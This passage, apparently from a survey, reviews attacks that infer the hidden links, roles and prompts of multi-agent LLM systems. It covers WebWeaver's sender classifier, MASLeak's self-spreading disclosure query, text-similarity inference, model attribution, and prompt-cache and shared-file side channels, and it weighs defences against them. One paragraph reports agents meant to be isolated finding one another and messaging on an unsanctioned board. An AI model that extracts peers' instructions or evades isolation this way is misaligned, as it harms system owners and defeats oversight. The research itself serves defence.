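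In the filter test described earlier, the older direct-question attack had an F1 of no more than 0.05 for any shape. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.01 to 0.04, lower than if it had ranked 19 candidates in the worst possible order, so it must have returned no ranking for many agents. This makes it a weak baseline for WebWeaver, since an attacker who gets no answers could still guess.

In a second test, Llama Guard, a model that screens messages for harmful content, protected the other agents. A fixed version of the request for context led to graph scores between 0.56 and 0.69, while a version adapted to get past the screening reached 0.72 on CSQA and 0.93 to 1.00 on the other datasets. The fixed request did worse than the completion model, which sends no requests to other agents, so an attacker who expects good screening would lose little by making no request.

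A compromised agent that stays silent also leaves nothing to detect. The completion model needed 15 to 35 seconds of preparation and added no work to the target system. The active version added 13 to 36 seconds to a run, compared with 9 to 32 seconds for the older attack.

### How far the results carry over

The role prompts in these experiments were fixed, and many were very distinctive. Of the roles Xiong and colleagues list for the 20-agent test, one converts the final decision into a strict data format, another rates an answer with a number between 0 and 1, a third argues against the majority view, and a fourth flags stereotypes as unsafe. A classifier can recognise a block of structured data largely by its format, regardless of writing style. In the purchasing system, Payment and the Auditor might both write short notes with an amount, a date and an invoice number, which would make them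 harder to tell apart.

On the other hand, a real attacker may be able to use differences between the agents' models, which the classifier in the experiments could not do because all agents in a run shared one model. In a system where each organisation brings its own agent, the models would probably differ.

The bigger doubt is how closely the training data resembled the target. In the threat model, the recordings come from a separate system that the attacker controls. In the description of the method, the attacker collects them from the compromised system itself, and the caption of the overview diagram reads that dialogues are "reused for both training and inference". These are very different attacks, because an attacker who already has labelled messages from the target, with senders and receivers, has most of the graph.

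The facts about the receiver make this worse because each agent hears only from its neighbours. In a recording with a known graph, the receiver's identity therefore narrows down the possible senders even without the message text. A classifier that memorises this graph can do well if the attacker meets the same graph again, but would make mistakes if the target has a different one.

The reconstructed graphs contain no false links, even though the classifier makes mistakes. This pattern would fit such a shortcut. On CSQA the classifier's precision is 0.88, so roughly one label in eight is wrong, and the published procedure adds a link for every sender the classifier names. Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one mistake in 20 messages. Either the procedure in practice required several messages to agree, or the wrong labels were almost always other true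 neighbours, as they would be if the classifier had learned who talks to whom. Testing the classifier without the facts about the receiver, on graphs missing from the training set, would show which explanation is right.

The reported scores are also inconsistent. In 12 of the 16 combinations of shape and dataset, WebWeaver's F1 lies outside the range between its precision and its recall, so the impossible F1 mentioned earlier was not an isolated slip. For chains on the Fact data, precision and recall are both 1.00 and F1 is 0.89, which no way of averaging can produce. The overall F1 for the same dataset is 1.00 with the neighbours' messages, but no single shape scores above 0.96. Xiong and colleagues conclude from the breakdown by shape that centralised systems are more exposed than sparse ones, citing an F1 of 0.51 for stars and 0.28 for chains, but those scores belong to CZRL, the graph-completion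 baseline. WebWeaver's scores on the same data are 0.92 and 0.87, and on the Fact data it did slightly worse on stars than on chains.

These limitations don't make the basic finding implausible, but they do make the exact scores weak evidence. A score of 1.00 doesn't mean that a real system's graph is certain to leak.

The models were small by the standards of 2026. Xiong and colleagues also ran the attack on Llama 3 70B and describe it as equally or more effective, but give no figures. They suggest, reasonably, that larger models keep more strictly to their roles, which makes each agent easier to recognise. But a more capable model should also be better at following an instruction to write in a neutral house style, and the experiments included no such instruction.

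The attack recovers links but not their directions. It can find that the Planner and Legal are connected, but not which of them gives the orders. When two agents send messages only one way, the direction may be more valuable than the link itself. If the Negotiator had to determine, for each of the ten hidden pairs, whether messages flow one way, the other way, both ways or not at all, it would face more than a million possibilities instead of 1,024.

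Nobody has reported a test on a live system. Xiong and colleagues decided against using real academic collaborations because these would involve people's unpublished work and require their consent. The *LLM Security Database*, a catalogue of published attacks kept by the security company Promptfoo, lists WebWeaver as reported only in its own paper, with no documented independent reproduction.

Later work tests similar attacks but does not repeat this one. Cheung and colleagues, two of whom also worked on WebWeaver, cite it but tested their defence against other methods. One method gave GPT-5.4 the agents' messages in order and asked it for the links. On directed graphs, this reached an F1 of a little over 0.62 without any defence. The best attack in the comparison, which measures how closely the agents' outputs depend on one another, reached over 0.87. These results support the view that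 text reveals links, but both methods use messages from the whole system, which the Negotiator gets only if its neighbours hand them over. The decoy defence in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* likewise addresses an attack by outside users.

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication study, although it again covers other attacks. It applies several published attacks to a film recommendation system in which agents represent users and films. One of these attacks, MASLeak, tries to extract agents' instructions and the links between them. The original observations carried over only in part. Attacks that extract information generally did better when each user agent dealt with more films per turn, so the number of contacts seems to matter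 even in a system built quite differently.

### Other evidence that writing gives agents away

Stylometry is an old technique for matching texts to human authors by style, and it can now use language models. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model on each of eight authors' books. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) combines a language model's judgement with measured features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and readability, much as WebWeaver's classifier combines meaning with counts of punctuation.

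An agent's writing style depends on its model and its instructions, whereas human authors choose their own. Two studies separate the influence of the model from that of the instructions, and together they make WebWeaver's classifier more plausible.

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, used the same prompt to have models from four companies analyse political statements, then removed the models' names from the texts. A small classifier attributed each text to one of the four models or to some other model. It reached an F1 of 0.978 on 24 statements that were not in its training data. Differences in topic could not explain this result, because all the models wrote about the same statements. Training on about 440 texts gave nearly the same score, while training on 220 gave 0.87.

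An attacker may not need a separate classifier. Dietrich also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify which of the four candidate models wrote a text, and it scored 0.71 without examples and 0.996 with 40 examples. Llama 3.3 70B scored only about 0.2 and 0.39, so the ability varies widely between models. If the Negotiator runs on a capable model, an attacker could ask it to identify its peers' models from what they write. This reveals each peer's model but not its role, and it helps to tell peers apart only if they use different models.

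White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, studied the harder case, in which agents share a model but have different instructions, as they do in WebWeaver's experiments. They wrote 20 sets of instructions, added 20 close variants, and had another agent hold ordinary conversations with each chatbot. Their system then had to decide whether two conversations involved the same chatbot. For instructions absent from its training data, it reached an AUC of 0.77 from one pair of conversations and 0.94 when it combined 50 conversations per chatbot.

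One message is weak evidence of who wrote it, but a compromised agent that stays in place for weeks collects many. When White and colleagues instead trained a classifier to pick the right instructions from a known list, its accuracy depended on how similar the candidates were. This supports the concern about WebWeaver's role prompts, since the instructions for a "devil's advocate" and a "final formatter" are very different.

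The same work weakens one of WebWeaver's assumptions, because a system that compares two texts needs neither recordings of the agents nor a list of their names. In the purchasing system, the Negotiator could use a similar system to group unsigned messages by author and estimate how many agents had written them. The grouping alone would not show that one set of messages came from an "Auditor", but their contents might.

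Dietrich recommends paraphrasing each agent's text before another agent sees it, but warns that this may change the meaning. Paraphrasing also may not be enough to hide who wrote the text, since White and colleagues found their comparison still useful after another model had paraphrased every reply. Paraphrasing changes an agent's punctuation and favourite phrases, but a message from Legal still has to contain a legal opinion, which may identify the sender.

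## What can be inferred from the system's final output alone

An ordinary user of a multi-agent system sees far less than a compromised agent does. An employee who asks the purchasing system for 200 chairs sees only the request and the final answer. Two published attacks still recover much of a system's communication graph with only this access.

An attacker who controls an agent and can also submit requests can learn everything an outside user can, plus whatever the agent sees. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) point out in *AgentLeak* that sensitive data passes through messages between agents, shared memory and tool inputs, none of which an audit of final outputs inspects. An attacker who has only the agent may learn less than an outside user, since an agent near the start of a chain, for example, may never see the final answer.

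### Making the agents report on themselves

*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MASLeak attack mentioned earlier. A revised version, *MASLeak*, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The attacker knows only what the system is for, such as giving financial advice. In the target system, the first agent receives the user's request, each agent passes its text to the next ones along fixed one-way links, and the last agent writes the answer. Each later agent sees only the output of the agents directly before it.

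Wang and colleagues exclude systems in which an orchestrator chooses the route during the run. The purchasing system doesn't fit their assumptions either, because its links are two-way, but a one-way chain from the Planner through the Negotiator and Legal to Payment would fit.

The attacker's query makes each agent disclose details about itself, including its name, instructions, tools and the name of the agent before it. Each agent also copies forward whatever earlier agents disclosed and passes on the request so that the next agent does the same, much as a computer worm spreads from machine to machine. In the four-agent chain, the final answer would contain four entries, and Payment's entry would name Legal as the agent before it. The attacker counts the entries to get the number of agents and links each agent to the one it named as coming before it to get the graph.

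For any one agent, the attack succeeds with probability

P(success) = P(request arrives) × P(agent discloses) × P(disclosure survives)

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps worked. The last factor is a particular problem for an outsider. If every later agent in a six-agent chain preserves the record 95% of the time, the first agent's entry survives all five of them only 77% of the time. A compromised agent in second place would read the same entry directly in the first agent's message.

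Because language models sometimes invent details, the attacker repeats the attack with different queries and keeps the details the answers have in common. Wang and colleagues needed 8.7 queries per system on average.

### How much MASLeak recovered

For the main test, Wang and colleagues generated 810 applications in software, finance and medicine, with three to six agents each. The graphs were chains, stars, trees, complete graphs and random graphs. The team scored the results in several ways:

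- For the number of agents, they used an F1 score.
- For the graph, they used graph edit similarity, 1 − *d*/*d*_max. Here *d* is the smallest number of changes that turns the inferred graph into the real one, and *d*_max is the largest possible number.
- For an agent's system prompt (its standing role) and its task instructions, they measured how close the extracted text was in meaning to the original. They also used a stricter test that counts only cases where the extracted text contains the whole original.
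- For tools, they counted whether the attacker identified the right one.

| Model | Agents found (F1) | Graph similarity | System prompt: similarity / whole text | Task instructions: similarity / whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.60 |
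| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.72 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.67 |

The abstract reports an average success rate of 87% for system prompts and task instructions, and 92% for architecture "in most cases". The paper doesn't explain how these averages were calculated. The 87% matches the mean of GPT-4o's two similarity scores, but the mean across all four models is 79%. The 87% therefore seems to measure how similar the recovered text was to the original. The share of prompts that the attack recovered in full is lower.

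As a baseline, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to guess the design from the task description alone. Its guesses reached a graph similarity of 0.43, against 0.90 for MASLeak in the same comparison. The attack clearly gets a lot of information from the answers, but a similarity of 0.90 doesn't mean that it found 90% of the links.

This method works especially well on chains because its starting point is already a chain. It links the agents in the order in which they appear in the answer, then corrects the links using the predecessors that the agents named. With GPT-4o, the attack found practically every agent in both chains and complete graphs, but its graph similarity was 0.96 to 0.98 for chains and only 0.83 to 0.84 for complete graphs.

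In more realistic tests, Wang and colleagues ran ten example applications from CrewAI, a framework for building multi-agent systems, on their own machines. The attack recovered the exact graph of eight, and the average similarity was 0.94. The lowest similarity was 0.50, for a screenplay-writing application. The team also recruited experts to build ten applications and publish them on Coze, a cloud platform for agents. Coze hides the designs of other people's applications, so the team could not have checked its results against those. The attack recovered seven of the ten graphs exactly, with an average similarity of 0.98. The experts modelled their applications on the most popular ones on Coze, which are typically chains, so the Coze results are weak evidence of how well the attack works on more complicated graphs.

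The published tables also appear to contain copying errors. A daily-routine tracker on Coze has the same eight scores, to three decimals, as a marketing application on CrewAI. Six of Qwen's scores for chains of software agents match GPT-4o's scores for trees. These duplicates are too few to overturn the general result, but they make small differences between the averages unreliable.

### Inferring links from texts that agree

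MASLeak gets the graph by having agents name their predecessors. The Communication Inference Attack (*CIA*; Wu, Lin and colleagues, ACL 2026) instead infers the links from what the agents write about the task.

The attacker is again an outside user, whose query makes agents carry their predecessors' reasoning forward so that it appears in the final answer. Across the test settings, the attack recovered 87% to 96% of the agents' texts, and the systems solved about as many tasks as with normal queries. The query also makes each agent stick to the task and explicitly take account of the texts it received. This makes linked agents write more alike, which strengthens the signal the attack measures.

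The texts appear in the order the agents finished. If two texts are similar enough in meaning, the attacker infers that the earlier agent sent its text to the later one. This inference can be wrong, because agents answer the same question and often run on the same model, so they can write similar things without communicating.

### An example with three agents

Suppose that the Researcher, the Negotiator and Legal all respond to the request for 200 chairs. The Negotiator proposes paying in instalments and sends its text to Legal, which comments on the proposal. The Researcher works separately and writes about the supplier's reviews. An attacker counts how often each text mentions four subjects:

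| | The 200 chairs | Reviews | Instalments | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiator | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Legal | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each row is a vector. The attacker can measure how closely two rows agree by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. All three texts mention the chairs six times because the user asked about chairs. Subtracting this common part, (6, 0, 0, 0), changes the similarities as follows:

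| Pair | Similarity before | Similarity after | Did one read the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and Negotiator | 0.80 | 0 | no |
| Researcher and Legal | 0.81 | 0 | no |
| Negotiator and Legal | 0.94 | 0.71 | yes |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the attacker would initially infer three links, two of them false. After the subtraction, only the true link remains.

The correction removes content shared by all the agents, but it can miss content shared by only some. If the Researcher and Legal had both read the supplier's terms and both mentioned a late-delivery fee, they would still look linked. Relayed information causes a similar problem, because if Legal tells Payment about the instalments, Payment's text will resemble the Negotiator's even though the two never exchange messages.

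### Learning what the texts have in common

Real texts don't come with a column for the shared subject, so Wu and colleagues train a small program to find the common part. An existing language model first turns agent *i*'s text into a vector **h**_i. The program splits this into a common part **b**_i and an individual part **d**_i, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

L = Σ ‖**h**_i − **ĥ**_i‖² − I(**b**_1; …; **b**_n) + Σ I(**d**_i; **b**_i)

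In the first term, **ĥ**_i is the program's attempt to rebuild the original vector from both parts. Without this term, the program could satisfy the other two by discarding the information that distinguishes the agents. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much information quantities contain about one another. The second term rewards common parts that are predictable from each other across agents, and the third penalises an individual part that still contains common material. To estimate mutual information, the attacker needs several versions of each text, which Wu and colleagues obtain by repeating each task with small variations.

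They also ask GPT-5 to name the three most likely links in each system. The program treats these as imperfect examples of real links and adjusts the individual parts so that the pairs GPT-5 named become more similar.

### What the link scores show

Wu and colleagues attacked systems whose graphs came from three automatic design methods, called G-Designer, AGP and ARG-Designer. The tasks covered general knowledge, programming and two sets of school mathematics problems, which makes twelve combinations. As baselines, they asked four language models to judge from the agents' texts how likely each pair was to have a link. The mean AUC scores over the twelve combinations are:

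| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Communication Inference Attack | 0.87 |
| the same, without the links suggested by GPT-5 | 0.80 |
| the same, with the common part directly subtracted | 0.75 |
| the same, without any correction for the common part | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 |

The individual results support the reported mean of 0.87 and peak of 0.99. One combination has an AUC of 0.810 in the main results but 0.748 in the tests of the method's components, and using the lower value gives a mean of 0.86. Correcting for the common part makes by far the largest difference. Without this correction, the attack does little better than chance. Direct subtraction resembles the example above, except that the program still has to learn the common part. It does worse than training a separate individual part, perhaps because any error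 in the common part directly affects the result.

If a compromised Negotiator obtained several of its peers' texts, an attacker could use the same correction to compare them. The attacker would not need the query that makes agents carry their reasoning into the final answer.

These results look weaker next to a blind guess that claims every possible link, because many of the tested graphs are dense. For one of the mathematics sets, G-Designer produced systems of five agents with 8.19 links on average. Information can only flow from earlier agents to later ones, so five agents can have at most ten links. An attacker who recovers the order of the agents and claims all ten gets an F1 of about 0.90, whereas the Communication Inference Attack scored 0.77. By the same calculation, the blind guess scores higher than the attack in seven of the eight combinations with a fixed number of agents. In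 the eighth, which has the sparsest graphs, with about nine of 21 possible links, the attack scores 0.78 and the blind guess about 0.60. This combination is the best evidence that the attack can turn the texts into a useful graph.

The peak AUC of 0.99 comes from systems with about three agents and three links. Three agents can have at most three one-way links without forming a loop, so nearly every possible link exists. Wu and colleagues conclude that simpler graphs are easier to infer, but in these systems, knowing the order of the agents is enough to infer almost the whole graph.

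The mean AUC is harder to dismiss, because AUC doesn't depend on how many pairs have a link. A high AUC and a modest F1 suggest that the attack ranks pairs well but its fixed cutoff of 0.5 rejects too many real links. However, Wu and colleagues say they scored all possible links but don't specify whether these include links from later agents to earlier ones. Including them would raise the AUC of any attacker who uses the agents' order.

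### Comparing the two attacks

| | MASLeak | Communication Inference Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | submits requests and reads final answers | the same |
| Systems tested | three to six agents in five common types of graph | about three to seven agents in automatically designed graphs |
| What must reach the answer | each agent's details and the name of its predecessor | the agents' reasoning, in order |
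| Evidence for a link | one agent names another | two texts agree after the correction |
| Measure | graph edit similarity | AUC |
| Result | 0.87 to 0.90, depending on the model | 0.87 on average |
| Score without evidence | 0.43, from guessing the design | 0.50, from random scores |

The attacks may not be equally good even though their results are similar, because the results were measured differently. Graph edit similarity scores a finished graph and counts mistakes about which agents exist. AUC scores a ranking of agent pairs before the attacker has decided which links to claim, so an attack can have a high AUC and still produce a poor graph. The systems and the models behind the agents also differed. To find out which attack recovers more, someone would have to run both on the same systems and score the graphs in the same way.

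MASLeak works only if the agents have access to their predecessors' names and will reveal them. The Communication Inference Attack could work even if every agent had a meaningless name, but only if the agents' texts reach the answer almost intact.

### Defences that the papers tested

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to stop agents from following instructions hidden in their input. One warns the agent about such instructions, one repeats the agent's real task after the input, and one puts markers around the input to identify it as data. The team applied each defence to every agent in the system:

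| Defence on every agent | Agents found (F1) | Graph similarity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| warning | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| repeated task | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| markers | 0.80 | 0.72 |

All three defences made the attack much less accurate, but it still did better than the guess from the task description. Wang and colleagues also measured response times 2.1 times as long with the defences, and they cite earlier work in which performance on normal tasks fell by more than 20%.

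Two detectors worked poorly. The first gives an agent a small test instruction with a known answer to check whether something else has taken over. Applied to every agent, it caught 26.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of normal runs. Applied to a single agent, it caught 18.2%, and the 2025 version gives a false-alarm rate of 9.1%. The second detector looked for text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, and reached an AUC of 0.71.

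MASLeak has to pass from agent to agent, so in a chain it fails if any agent blocks it. Defending every agent gives the owner more chances to stop it. Defending only the first agent, which receives users' requests, gave weaker protection and would not help against an attack started by a compromised agent further along the chain.

Processing the messages between agents also reduced the leak. When the system summarised long messages, the similarity of the extracted task instructions fell from 0.82 to 0.49. Removing content that didn't fit the expected form lowered it to 0.52. System prompts leaked only slightly less, falling from 0.76 to 0.66 with summarising and 0.68 with filtering. Wang and colleagues don't report the graph scores for these tests. A summary could drop most of an agent's instructions and still keep the short line that names its predecessor.

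The April 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper does not test a defence, but *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* describes a decoy defence against an attack by outside users. Summaries might also work against the Communication Inference Attack, because they would remove much of the text it compares.

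## When agents share a model, a service or an environment

A message protocol controls what reaches the Negotiator, but it cannot limit what an attacker works out from things the Negotiator already has. If the whole purchasing system runs on one language model and the attacker has a copy of it, they can experiment on the copy indefinitely without sending any messages.

A protocol can pass the simulation test even though the attacker can predict much of what the peers will do, because the simulator described earlier may use everything the compromised agent starts with, including its model. Services and storage that the agents share are also outside the protocol, so a proof about its messages doesn't cover them.

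### Rehearsing a peer on a shared model

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Two agents with the same weights behave differently mainly because they have different instructions, tools and messages. An attacker with a copy of the weights can write plausible instructions for Legal, give them to the copy, and see how it responds to a draft contract. WebWeaver also uses an imitation system, but to collect training examples. An imitation that runs on the peers' own model should resemble the real system more closely.

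Rehearsal may also expose a peer's contacts. Suppose the imitation Legal answers the same draft fifty times and never mentions a budget. If the real Legal replies that the draft exceeds the quarterly budget, it may have got this information from another agent, though it could also have come from a document or a line in Legal's instructions.

The attacker can also use the copy to score messages. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model would write a particular message in a particular role:

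P(message | role) = P(token 1 | role) × P(token 2 | role, token 1) × …

Suppose the purchasing system removes names and the Negotiator receives an unsigned message. Any of the five peers could have written it, and the attacker considers them equally likely. The message turns out to be 8 times as likely under Legal's instructions as under those of each other peer. Bayes' rule then gives

P(Legal | message) = 8 / (8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

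If the same sender writes a second message that points to Legal just as strongly, and the two messages are independent, the factors multiply:

P(Legal | both messages) = 64 / (64 + 4) = 64/68 ≈ 0.94

If the second message only repeats the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.67.

A 100-token message can produce a factor of 8 if each token is, on average, only about 2% likelier under Legal's instructions, since 1.021^100 ≈ 8. But the factor disappears if the attacker's guess at Legal's instructions makes each token about 2% less likely than the real instructions would. The attacker also can't see most of the messages the sender had read before writing, and these could change the probabilities by much more than 2%.

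The attacker therefore needs access to the model's probabilities and a good guess at the role prompts, which an attack like MASLeak might supply. Anyone who can download the weights can compute the probabilities. If a service returns only text, the attacker could instead generate many replies in each role and compare them with the message, but this would be less precise.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this calculation on agents' roles, so the example is reasoning rather than a measured result. The closest evidence is in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), where Llama 3.1 70B wrote text in one persona and then processed it in the same persona or a different one. The model's entropy, or uncertainty about what comes next, was lowest when the two personas matched, so instructions leave a trace that a copy of the same model can detect. Processing the text with a different model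 always raised the entropy, which suggests that a true copy works better than a substitute. However, the personas include a pirate and a scientist, who probably write less alike than Payment and the Auditor do.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses a model to test whether it wrote a given 300-token text. The test worked well when the candidate models came from different families, and most of its errors involved models from the same family. Two agents that use the same model in different roles are probably even harder to tell apart.

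### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

An attacker without access to the probabilities might ask a model whether it wrote a message. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own writing, as relying on the text's statistical regularities, because the model has no memory of writing it.

Experiments have given mixed results on how well models recognise their own output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three of them. Panickssery and colleagues found some ability, which became very strong with further training. Davidson and colleagues used other prompts and found that models just picked the answer they rated best. Laine and colleagues got results clearly above chance for only some models. Instruction training also seems to matter. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites an experiment in which the instruction-trained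 version of Llama 3 8B succeeded and the base version did poorly.

The base rate also matters in *Know Thyself? On the Incapability and Implications of AI Self-Recognition* (2025), in which ten models each wrote 100 texts and then judged whether each of the 1,000 texts was their own. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time.

Even perfect self-recognition wouldn't help the Negotiator tell its peers apart if they all run on its own model, because it would recognize every message as that model's output. Self-recognition would be more useful in a mixed system, where it could show the attacker which peers share the Negotiator's model and are therefore easy to rehearse against.

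### Identifying the model behind a message

Writing habits can distinguish peers that run on different models, as Dietrich's experiment showed. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a trained classifier can identify an instruction-trained model better than chance from just the first few tokens of a reply.

Some recent models can often name the company behind a text without a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then gave single texts to five other or overlapping models and asked which model had written each one. The five had no web access or other tools:

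| Model asked | Right company, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right company, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

If Legal runs on a Claude model and Payment on a GPT model, an attacker may be able to tell them apart from one message each. But Payment's short notes would give the attacker much less evidence than the whole stories and articles in this test.

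The attacker would learn less about which exact model to rehearse with. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three oldest models but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The three best performers also attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

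### One model or several

The owner of a system therefore faces a trade-off:

| | One model for all agents | A different model for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| To imitate a peer, an attacker needs | a good guess at its instructions | the same, plus its model |
| The models' writing habits reveal | nothing about who is who | which model each peer runs on |
| Remaining differences between peers | roles, tools and information | the same |

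A single model doesn't make the agents indistinguishable, since Xiong and colleagues' classifier recognised senders that all ran on the same model.

If a company uses only public models, running its agents on different ones makes imitation only slightly harder, because an attacker who identifies a model can download it or pay to use it. The mix also gives the attacker an extra clue about each sender. One shared model therefore looks like the better choice for secrecy in such a company, though nobody appears to have compared the two designs using the same agents and tasks. The owner may have other reasons to mix models, such as cost or quality.

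### What a shared cache reveals

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, and many services store the result in a prompt cache. When another prompt begins with the same tokens, the service reuses the stored result and the answer starts sooner. An unusually fast answer therefore suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. A victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters one or more times. An attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token arrived. The team compared 250 of these times with 250 for new random prompts, using a significance threshold of 10^−8.

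Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. Average precision, a measure of how well response times separated cached from uncached requests, was mostly around 0.8, where chance would be about 0.5. It stayed fairly high for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more but fell to chance for very short ones. After they reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

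Suppose the attacker in the purchasing system has a copy of instructions that an Auditor might use, perhaps from a public template. A cache hit would confirm that some agent is running on them. If the Negotiator didn't know that an Auditor existed, this would break agent privacy. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, point out that a hit doesn't identify the account that sent the prompt, and that the test works only until the service deletes the entry. The attacker's own test also creates an entry, so a repeated test could hit that entry even if no agent uses the instructions.

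A hit on the Auditor's instructions doesn't reveal its links either. In principle, the attacker could test a peer's instructions followed by a message that another agent might have sent it. A hit on the combined text would suggest that the peer had received the message, but the attacker would have to guess every token of the instructions and the message correctly.

Recovering an unknown prompt piece by piece is harder. Gu and colleagues couldn't do it in practice. Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words through one commercial route, but each word was one of only four known options. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) cites three attacks with success rates of up to 100% against unprotected installations of two open-source serving programs. An attacker can confirm that a certain agent exists without recovering an unknown prompt.

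### Who shares a cache today

Providers' current caching rules separate customers better than the rules Gu and colleagues found, but they may not separate one customer's agents from each other. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company isolates caches by organisation and, on its own API, also by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. If all six purchasing agents use the same workspace, the Negotiator shares a cache with every peer that runs on the same model. The attacker doesn't need to time responses, because each response includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. Prompts must reach a minimum length to be cached, between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Cache entries last five minutes by default, and each use renews them.

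To exploit this, the attacker must send chosen requests to the service and read the usage figures. An attacker who has only planted instructions in a web page may control what the Negotiator writes but lack this access.

Gateways can also undo the separation between customers. A gateway forwards requests to several providers, often under its own account, so a provider may treat many customers as one. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested three providers in November and December 2025. None shared a cache between accounts that called it directly, but all three did when requests went through the gateway OpenRouter. Every cross-account test through OpenRouter produced a cache hit at Groq, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI.

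Sun and colleagues used a stricter test with four requests. Alice sends a prompt, Bob sends the same one, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated prompt. If Alice and Bob share a cache, only Bob's copy and Alice's repeat should produce hits. Alice's repeat checks that the cache works, and Bob's unrelated prompt checks that the service doesn't report hits for everything. For one week in the summer of 2026, the team selected 28 heavily used model labels on OpenRouter. They found cache sharing for 12 and no sharing for one on the route tested. Another 11 gave inconclusive results and four were not tested, so none of the 16 labels without confirmed sharing is known to be safe.

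Running models in-house removes the outside provider but can expose agents on the same machine to each other. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack in which one program reconstructs another's model output from traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same machine share. The Negotiator might be able to do this to Legal if both run on the same machine.

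### Discovering peers through files and networks

Agents often share folders, databases or a long-term memory. A file named "audit-notes-march" would reveal the Auditor to the Negotiator even if the two never exchanged a message. Modification times could also suggest links between agents, for instance if Payment's file always changes a few seconds after Legal's. Error messages can reveal that a file exists, as they can for A2A tasks.

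In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had noticed one another through a shared software package store that did not keep its users' activity separate.

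Any place that one agent can write to and another can read works as a link between them, whatever its intended purpose. A designer who draws the communication graph from message links alone will miss this link.

### Countermeasures

The evidence is strongest for separate caches. Sun and colleagues tested one provider by varying the account credentials and the namespace, a label the service uses to look up cached prompts. When two users shared both, one read the other's cached prompt in all five trials. When either differed, this happened in none of the five. Fahey likewise found no cache sharing through OpenRouter when customers supplied their own provider keys. These experiments involved customers of a service, but the same method should separate agents within one company. The owner could give each purchasing agent its own workspace, as Sun and colleagues report that Anthropic allows up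 to 100 per organisation.

Separating agents' caches slows responses because agents can no longer reuse one another's processed text. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that isolating caches raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. Agents may keep most of the benefit of sharing if they share the cache for the public beginning of their prompts and separate only after it. Sun and colleagues modelled a cost increase of 1.7% to 2.5% for this design, and Addagada estimates that a similar one keeps 93% of the benefit.

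Yan and Zhang's defence keeps the shared cache but **delays answers** so that hits look like misses. The delays begin after someone has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive beginning. In their tests, this reduced three published attacks to almost random guessing. It suits the purchasing system less well, because an attacker who already has a suspected copy of the Auditor's instructions needs only one attempt to test it, and can make that attempt before the delays begin.

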